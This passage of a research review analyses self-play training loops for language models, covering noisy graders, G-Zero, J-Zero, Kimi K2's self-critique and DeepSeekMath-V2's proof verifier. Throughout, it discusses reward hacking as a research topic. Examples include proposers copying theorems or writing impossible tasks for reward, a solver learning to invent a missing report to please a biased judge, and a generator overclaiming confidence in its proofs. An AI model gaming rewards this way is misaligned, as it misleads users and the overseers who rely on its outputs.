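The claim that no reward is sufficient without a gate holds only for the Python runs. Without a gate in the small language, the self-consistency solvers collapsed but the grounded solvers did not. Pu and colleagues reply that a deterministic language acts as a gate because it rules out ambiguous tasks. That is reasonable, but it limits the claim to loops whose tasks can be ambiguous. The small-language scores are also noisy because each comes from 150 problems, and the best ungated run (0.58) and the worst gated run (0.60) differ by only three problems.

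There is stronger evidence against the claim that a gate is sufficient. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote reward caused a collapse after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, even though these were human-written competition problems, about as clean as a task pool gets. The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* lasted at most 700 steps of eight tasks each, or 5,600 tasks including many repeats. They may have been too short to show this kind of collapse, though the comparison is rough because the models and settings differ. A study by He and colleagues also found that voting stays stable on a small set of problems, and a pool that gains one task per step might benefit from the same effect.

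This kind of filter also checks only that a task has a definite answer. Lean accepted the proofs of the degenerate "or" theorems in Bailey and colleagues' loop, and a brute-force search certified the puzzles in Allen and Stäblein's project that became too easy for the model to learn from. Both failures came from the proposer's reward.

Outside code and formal mathematics, developers rarely have such a gate. R-Zero's filter, which relies on agreement among attempts, let invalid questions through more often than valid ones. R-Quest's validity check, which was trained on a stronger model's verdicts, is closer to a real gate. The version of R-Quest without this check collapsed over ten rounds, as Pu and colleagues' argument would predict.

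### Noisy verifiers on fixed tasks

If rewards mattered little, self-training should still work with a bad grader. The clearest evidence comes from training on fixed tasks, where the grader can make mistakes but no model can propose new tasks in response to them.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a pass-or-fail grader that makes random mistakes. Let TPR be the share of right answers that it passes and FPR the share of wrong answers that it passes. Their difference, J = TPR − FPR, is known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. A right answer's average reward exceeds a wrong one's by J, and GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the advantages differ on average by J/σ. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the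 rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero however noisy the grader is, and noise only slows the process. If J is negative, training makes the model worse.

The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10,239 Python problems, with the unit tests' verdicts flipped at fixed rates. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

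| Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | J | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of direction near J = 0 is clear. Rad and colleagues also predict that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same accuracy, but the runs were too short to test that.

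At J = 0.3, passing wrong answers did more harm than failing right ones. The paper connects this to its formulas for late training, but those formulas favour the grader whose only error is passing wrong answers. The equation above explains the result better. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 for the grader whose only error is failing right answers and 0.7 for the other, so the first gives a stronger push early on.

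Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied the effect of grouping errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and, with probability p, inverted every test result for the whole group of attempts at a problem. Inverting a group reverses the sign of its advantages, so the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one. At p = 0.2, it is 60% of its normal size and still has the correct sign.

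Late in training, the model's average score was within 1 point of the clean result (0.890) at every tested noise rate up to 20%, about 2 points below it at 30%, and substantially lower from 40%. *Survive or Collapse* cites this work as showing that training tolerates 15% noise, but Plesner and colleagues claim no general threshold, because there were only 90 validation problems and the confidence intervals allow larger losses. At p = 0.1, flipping attempts independently seemed to do more harm than inverting whole groups, which makes sense because independent flips can rank a wrong answer above a right one in the same group.

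The noise in these experiments is new each time a problem comes up, so no wrong answer is rewarded consistently. But a model used as the grader repeats its errors. When Qwen3 4B predicted the test results instead of a program running the tests, the 8B model's score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the 4B model rose. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the 8B model's score peaked at 0.871. Wilson and colleagues found a similar contrast between random errors and errors that follow a rule.

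These results are consistent with the collapse in self-play, although Pu and colleagues present them as a contrast. They treat the gate as a classifier with J = 1 − ε, note that J stays positive for every ε below 1, and conclude that self-play needs a J well above zero. But *Rate or Fate?* defines J for the grader that scores answers, and in the leak-rate runs that grader was the solver's agreement with itself. If ten of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other six are right, a majority vote passes every wrong attempt and no right one, so J = −1 for that question. Rad and colleagues' theory then predicts that training makes the model worse on it. Leakage fills the pool with questions on which agreement is a poor sign of correctness, so the grader gets worse as the pool does. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training but leave that case for later work.

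When the tasks are fixed, the reward can also be corrected directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a substitute reward that equals the clean one on average when both error rates are known. For a pass-or-fail reward r, the only such substitute is (r − FPR)/J. GRPO would cancel this correction whenever J is positive, because its normalized advantages do not change when all rewards are shifted or multiplied by a positive constant. The paper also derives a correction that reweights the update and needs only the rate at which the grader fails right answers. Both corrections assume that the error rates they use can be measured, which is difficult when the proposer keeps changing the tasks.

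### A better proposer reward behind a gate

*CompassPlay* (September 2026) makes the best case for working on rewards. Its gradient-alignment reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on maths. These gains are much smaller than the effect of the gate in Python, but they reflect faster learning in a loop that was already stable.

The comparison at equal steps also overstates the method's advantage, because computing the gradients makes each step slower. A full run took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. At 69 GPU-hours, *CompassPlay* led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on maths, and at 60 GPU-hours the two scored about the same.

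In a second experiment, using Lean, a strict filter did not stop the proposer from copying. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, with the solver's proof of the old theorem as the reference. The easiest way to earn the alignment reward was to repeat the old theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies of the ones in the prompt, and many of these changed only the names. Lean accepted the proofs because the theorems were true.

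To prevent this, the developers multiplied the reward by the share of words that the two statements don't have in common:

$$r = \cos(g_{\text{task}},\, g_{\text{ref}})\,\times\,\big(1 - J_{\text{words}}\big)$$

Here J_words (unrelated to Youden's index) is the number of distinct tokens that the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either one. Copying fell below 0.5%. A reward for novelty alone also stopped the copying, but that run solved fewer target theorems than the run with the difficulty reward.

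The combined reward matched the difficulty reward's final total of 2,010 of Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems with 40% fewer GPU-hours. It reached that total at iteration 93 but had solved only 21 more theorems by iteration 150. The curves are nearly flat by then, so a small lead in theorems solved translates into a large saving in iterations. Each method also ran only once. Even the run full of copies solved slightly more theorems than the difficulty reward, perhaps because the solver also attempts every unsolved target directly.

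### Whether the tasks contain anything to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) take a third position in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They consider good rewards necessary but not sufficient, and argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contains more for the model to learn than the previous round's.

To make "more to learn" precise, they ask how briefly a model could describe the data. Among all models within a given size and computing budget, let P* be the one that minimises

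$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where |P| is the length of the model's own description and the second term is the average cost of whatever it fails to predict in the data X. They call |P*| the learnable information. A thousand copies of "1 + 1 = 2" contain almost none, because a tiny model predicts them perfectly. A thousand questions with coin-toss labels also contain almost none, because no model can predict the labels, and the second term is large. Tasks worth training on fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on the model that learns from them.

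Liu and colleagues estimate learnable information from how much better a model predicts each training token at the end of training than when it first sees it. On tasks like Absolute Zero's, induction had much more learnable information than deduction or abduction. During self-play, the estimate fluctuated rather than rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems began to repeat the same patterns.

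They recommend feeding the solver's improvements back into the proposer and verifier, letting the model's size and reasoning length grow, and having the loop seek out new material. The last recommendation is consistent with the ceiling under a strict gate, where the proposer ran out of suitable new tasks, and with the gains Yue and colleagues got from starting with a document. But they did not test any of the three as a fix. In their self-play experiment, the swings and the decline occurred together, which doesn't establish that steadier information would have prevented the decline.

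The measure also ignores whether the labels are correct. If every label were wrong by the same rule, a model could learn the rule, and the data would score well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some learnable information may be useless for the task and that few people have validated the estimation method. They recommend tracking accuracy alongside the measure.

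## One model as task setter, solver and judge on open-ended work

Checks like the Python or Lean one only work on tasks with a checkable answer, which a request for a resignation email or a travel plan doesn't have. When a model trains on open-ended tasks it sets itself, a judge's scores usually determine the reward for both setting the tasks and solving them, so flaws in the tasks and flaws in the judge can reinforce each other.

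Suppose the proposer earns more when the solver's answers score low, and it writes "Summarise the attached report in 50 words" without attaching a report. The best answer points out that the report is missing. A judge biased towards complete, confident answers scores this answer 0.2 and a summary of an invented report 0.7. If most attempts are honest, the average score is low and the proposer earns a high reward. The gap between the scores also makes the task look useful for training, and the solver learns to invent reports. With a sound judge, the same task would have taught the solver to be honest, and a complete request would have given the biased judge less to get wrong.

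Two systems from 2026 run loops of this kind. G-Zero (May) uses no judge, while J-Zero (August) trains a judge along with the task setter and solver.

### G-Zero: hints in place of a judge

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the judge because a model trained against one can exploit its bias toward length and formatting, and because the judge's ability limits what the model can learn. Huang had also led R-Zero. The loop starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and each round has four steps.

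1. The proposer writes a request that a user might make, plus a short hint on how to answer it well. In one example from its prompt, the request is for a warm resignation email, and the hint advises specific thanks, a brief reason for leaving and an offer to help with the transition.
2. The solver answers without the hint. The loop then measures how much less probable that answer becomes once the solver sees the hint, and GRPO rewards the proposer for a large change.
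3. The updated proposer writes new requests and hints, and the solver answers each request once with the hint and once without.
4. The answer written with the hint becomes the winner of a preference pair and the other becomes the loser. DPO trains the solver on these pairs without showing it the hint, so it learns to answer as if it had received one.

The measure in step 2, called Hint-δ, is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t\mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\big]$$

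where q is the request, h is the hint, and a₁ to a_T are the tokens of the answer written without the hint.

A large δ does not require that the request be hard for the solver or that the hint supply something it lacks, although Huang and colleagues argue that it requires both. If δ were a sum over tokens instead of an average, its expected value would be the KL divergence between the solver's answers without and with the hint, which measures how much the answers differ, whether or not the hint improves them. For example, if the request is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the hint is "Answer in Latin verse", the plain answer becomes very improbable and δ is large, although the question is easy and the hint is useless.

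The proposer also effectively sets the standard for good answers, because the hinted answer always wins. If its hints specify headings and a closing summary, the solver learns to include them.

Several safeguards limit this:

- **Repetition:** a request loses reward equal to the share of the batch with similar wording, as in R-Zero.
- **Hint length:** a hint loses 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond the first 200.
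- **Large shifts:** only the half of the pairs with the lower δ enter training, partly because a hint with a very large effect may have given the answer away. This rule would probably discard the Latin verse too.
- **Answer length:** the loop discards pairs in which the winner is more than 2.5 times as long as the loser. The DPO loss also averages over tokens, so long answers do not dominate the update.
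- **Degenerate text:** filters remove answers that repeat themselves or begin by copying the request.

The length rule still lets winners be twice as long as losers in every pair. The filter on δ is relative, so it always keeps half the pairs, even if the proposer shifts towards hints that mostly change style. δ rose from the first round to the second. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the proposer finding deeper hints for a stronger solver, but more disruptive hints would also raise δ.

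The method depends on the hinted answer being better, and the paper does not report how often it was. By its theorem, at least one round's model comes close to the best achievable policy, but the bound includes a term for wrong labels that the theorem assumes is small.

After two rounds of G-Zero, the average of seven scores rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77% to 43.90% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Four of the seven scores are variants of a single instruction-following test. The only open-ended benchmark was AlpacaEval, judged by Qwen3-235B. Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, while Qwen's went from 8.9% to 8.5%. The sampling error is about 1.5 points for Llama and 1 point for Qwen, so Llama's gain is probably real, but Qwen did not measurably change on the open-ended work that G-Zero was built for.

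Huang and colleagues also varied the δ filter on Qwen for one round. Keeping the upper half of the pairs gave a slightly better chat score than keeping the lower half (9.68 against 9.07) but lower scores on maths and instruction following. All variants averaged between 34.0 and 35.0, compared with 33.95 before training, so the choice of filter mattered little. They did not test the penalties separately.

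### J-Zero: training the judge inside the loop

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) kept the judge in *J-Zero*, but they expected a frozen judge to stop being useful once the solver's answers became too good for it to tell apart. The proposer and solver begin as copies of one model. The judge is a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2, which its developers had already trained on preference data, so the "zero data" in the paper's title covers the tasks and answers but not the judge's starting knowledge.

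1. The proposer writes tasks and trains for five GRPO steps. Its reward is 1 minus the judge's average score for the solver's answers, minus a penalty for repeated wording. A badly formatted task gets −1 or less.
2. The updated proposer writes a larger pool of tasks. The data gate keeps those on which the judge's scores for the solver's answers vary most.
3. The solver trains on these tasks for 15 steps, with the judge's score as its only reward.
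4. The judge trains for eight steps on preference pairs from tasks that the loop has set aside.

The proposer's reward rises as the solver's score falls toward zero, so impossible requests earn the most reward. The gate should remove requests on which every answer is equally bad. But it cannot separate score variation caused by differences in answer quality from variation caused by judge bias. In this invented example, the two sources of variation are independent, so their variances add.

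| Task | Spread from quality | Spread from the judge's length bias | Total spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers differ mostly in substance | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Answers differ mostly in length | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The gate favors the second task, where length accounts for 85% of the variance in the scores. GRPO then rescales those scores and trains the solver mostly on length. Chu and colleagues put no length penalty in the solver's reward and do not report how long its answers became.

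If the judge labelled its own training data, it could reinforce its own biases, as the meta-judge did in Meta-Rewarding. Chu and colleagues therefore label each of the judge's training pairs by how the loop produced the two answers. In half of the pairs, they label the solver's answer as better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer tasks. In the other half, the proposer splits a task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. They label this combined answer as better than the solver's ordinary answer.

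Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model from Anthropic, checked these labels by comparing each pair in both orders. In the first iteration, the solver's answer beat the proposer's 87.9% of the time, but the combined answer beat the ordinary one only 21.1% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 55% of the labels were right. Combined answers lost most comparisons for three iterations and later won 70% to 80% of them. The solver's win rate against the proposer fell to about 66%.

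In one published decomposition, the task asks for a coffee shop's marketing plan and mentions opening a second location after six months, but none of the five subtasks covers the second location. The combined answer could therefore omit it, although the proposer sees the original task when it combines the parts and may add it back. The label would favour the combined answer either way. G-Zero similarly assumes that hinted answers are better, without a check like this one.

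Despite these errors, the judge improved on RM-Bench, a public set of answer pairs for testing reward models. Over the ten iterations, its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, and fell from 97.4% to 96.7% on the easy pairs, where the better answer is more elaborate. Training therefore reduced the judge's reliance on polish, which is good evidence against the worry that longer combined answers would train it to favor length. However, the answers in RM-Bench did not come from J-Zero's solver.

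### How much the trained judge contributed

The table gives averages for Qwen3-4B-Base over benchmarks with checkable answers and over three open-ended benchmarks.

| Training | Checkable answers | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero, no subtask pairs | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| J-Zero, no solver-against-proposer pairs | 53.68 | 19.55 |
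| Full J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Chu and colleagues identify the judge's training as the main reason J-Zero kept improving for ten iterations, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at the second. A run with a frozen judge kept pace with the full system for about three iterations and then levelled off. That run still achieved 82% of the full gain on checkable answers and 60% on open-ended work, and it accounts for about 65% and 46%, respectively, of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero. A good reward model trained on outside data therefore supplied most of the lead on checkable answers, while updating that model supplied slightly more than half of the lead on open-ended work.

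Another experiment fits poorly with the idea that a frozen judge's ability sets a ceiling. The run with a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge scored 19.58 on open-ended work, while the run with a frozen 8-billion-parameter judge scored 16.37. Training the judge raised the score at both sizes, by 2.75 and 4.44 points, which is similar to the 3.21-point gap between the two frozen runs.

Other language models graded the open-ended benchmarks, with Qwen3.6-27B grading AlpacaEval and the difficult prompts in Arena-Hard, and Google's Gemma 4 31B grading creative writing. No human raters evaluated G-Zero or J-Zero. Two-thirds of the open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark averages to decide when to stop each method, which favours the method whose scores vary most between checkpoints.

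The gains nearly disappeared on a model already trained to follow instructions. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct improved from 44.13 to 46.02 on checkable answers and from 16.97 to 17.32 on open-ended work. Much of the improvement in the Qwen base models may therefore have come from learning to respond like an assistant, as probably happened in Absolute Zero and TTRL. The smaller Llama model may also have had less to gain.

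### Kimi K2 as its own critic

In J-Zero the judge and the solver have different weights, but Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI model with about a trillion parameters, grades its own answers on open-ended work. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on two kinds of task. Programs or other checks grade verifiable tasks, such as maths and code. For work like creative writing, the model compares its own answers in pairs. The paper gives writing a research report as a typical example of work that no program can verify.

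Moonshot first taught the model to judge during supervised fine-tuning, using public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt and ranks them against three kinds of rubric:

- core rubrics, which reward concise and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery;
- prescriptive rubrics, which aim to prevent reward hacking by forbidding answers that open with praise for the user or explain why they are good answers;
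- rubrics that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its own preferences.

The critic also keeps training on K2's answers to verifiable tasks, where the right verdict is known. If it prefers the wrong one of two maths solutions, the update can correct it. Moonshot expects this to improve the critic's judgment on subjective tasks too. That is plausible for skills such as noticing a gap in an argument, but maths problems can't teach the critic whether a condolence letter is too effusive. If confident solutions are more often correct, these updates could even strengthen the critic's preference for confident answers.

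Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when the subject is uncertain, because the rules discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation. The two prescriptive rubrics printed in *Kimi K2* do not mention hedging, so the critic may apply the rule against self-description broadly. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty also made answers more confident. In K2's case, rules against flattery and self-praise may have had that effect, although Moonshot calls it a potential side effect and does not say how large it is.

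As a separate safeguard against long answers, every training example has a token budget that depends on the type of task, and an answer that exceeds it is cut off and penalised. The budget sets only a maximum, like the limit that Raj and colleagues settled on, so an answer can still fill it with padding.

People judged K2's open-ended work in more than 3,000 blind votes on the LMSYS Arena website, which ranked it fifth overall and first among open models in July 2025. On Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, K2 won 54.5% of comparisons on difficult prompts and 85.0% on creative writing. It also won 60% to 65% of comparisons against each of three rival models on Moonshot's private Chinese benchmark. The human votes are the strongest evidence because the voters had no part in training, but they measure the whole model rather than the effect of self-critique. Moonshot credits self-critique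 with improvements in areas such as creative writing but reports no comparison run to support this.

### A proof verifier that a second model checks

Written mathematical proofs fall between the two kinds of task. A proof is right or wrong, but no program can check one written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model as a verifier for such proofs. The team collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample of them as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier lists the faults it finds in a proof and then gives a score. It earned more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

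A verifier could exploit this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing errors that did not exist. Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those grades. The verifier's reward became its score accuracy times the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of score accuracy, but the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them. Unlike the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding, the meta-verifier was trained on human grades and had specific claims to check.

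The model that writes proofs, the generator, must also grade its own work. It writes a proof and then an evaluation of it, and the verifier marks both. The reward, for a correctly formatted response, is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score for it, and m is the meta-verification rating of its evaluation. With m = 1, the formula gives these rewards.

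| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator therefore gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting that a proof has failed and nothing for claiming that it succeeded. But the reward does not encourage the generator to report exactly how unsure it is. If it is 60% sure that its proof is perfect and otherwise expects a 0, it maximizes its expected reward by claiming a full 1, as long as m does not depend on the claim.

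Each iteration trains the verifier first and then starts the generator from the verifier's weights. A checkpoint that can both generate and verify proofs becomes the next verifier. In the last two iterations, the models replaced the mathematicians as the source of new labels. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether the reported errors are real. A proof gets a low score if enough analyses with confirmed errors agree on that score, and a score of 1 if no analysis finds a real error. The loop drops unclear cases or sends them to experts.

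Repeated analysis works well on errors that the verifier sometimes catches. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding an error, 30 independent analyses all miss it only 4% of the time. An error that the verifier always misses still leads to a label of 1 however many analyses are run, just as a majority vote cannot correct an answer that a model consistently gets wrong. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they do not give a rate of agreement.

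The same final verifier graded two of the experiments, including one in which the new model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems. Those results are weak evidence because the generator had trained to satisfy this verifier and the other models had not. The competition results are much better evidence because mathematicians graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It generated many proofs per problem and refined them until one passed 64 separate checks that it ran itself. The mathematicians fully accepted the same proofs that had passed all 64 checks, so the model's grading had remained informative on hard problems after several iterations.

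### What the large models add

These two cases show that people outside the loop can rate a model highly when self-grading is part of its training. But both developers began with human judgments and kept adding outside information for part or all of training. Moonshot used verifiable tasks, and DeepSeek used mathematicians until the last two iterations. J-Zero's pretrained judge plays a similar role. None of the three is evidence about a loop that starts with no outside judgments.

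Neither large-model project tests the combined failure from the invented report. DeepSeek took its problems from a competition website, and Moonshot does not describe rewarding K2 for writing difficult prompts. The small-model studies cover that combination only in part. Neither G-Zero nor J-Zero counted how many of its requests were incomplete or contradictory, the flaws that accumulated in R-Zero's questions.

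Moonshot's account does not separate the effect of the self-critique from that of the rubrics, the verifiable tasks or the fine-tuning, and Shao and colleagues do not report how well the generator would have done without the meta-verifier or the automatic labels. Answering these questions would need ablations. It is also unclear whether either grader drifted. Moonshot could probably measure this easily for K2's critic, which keeps training on tasks with known results, by checking its accuracy on new tasks of that kind at each stage.
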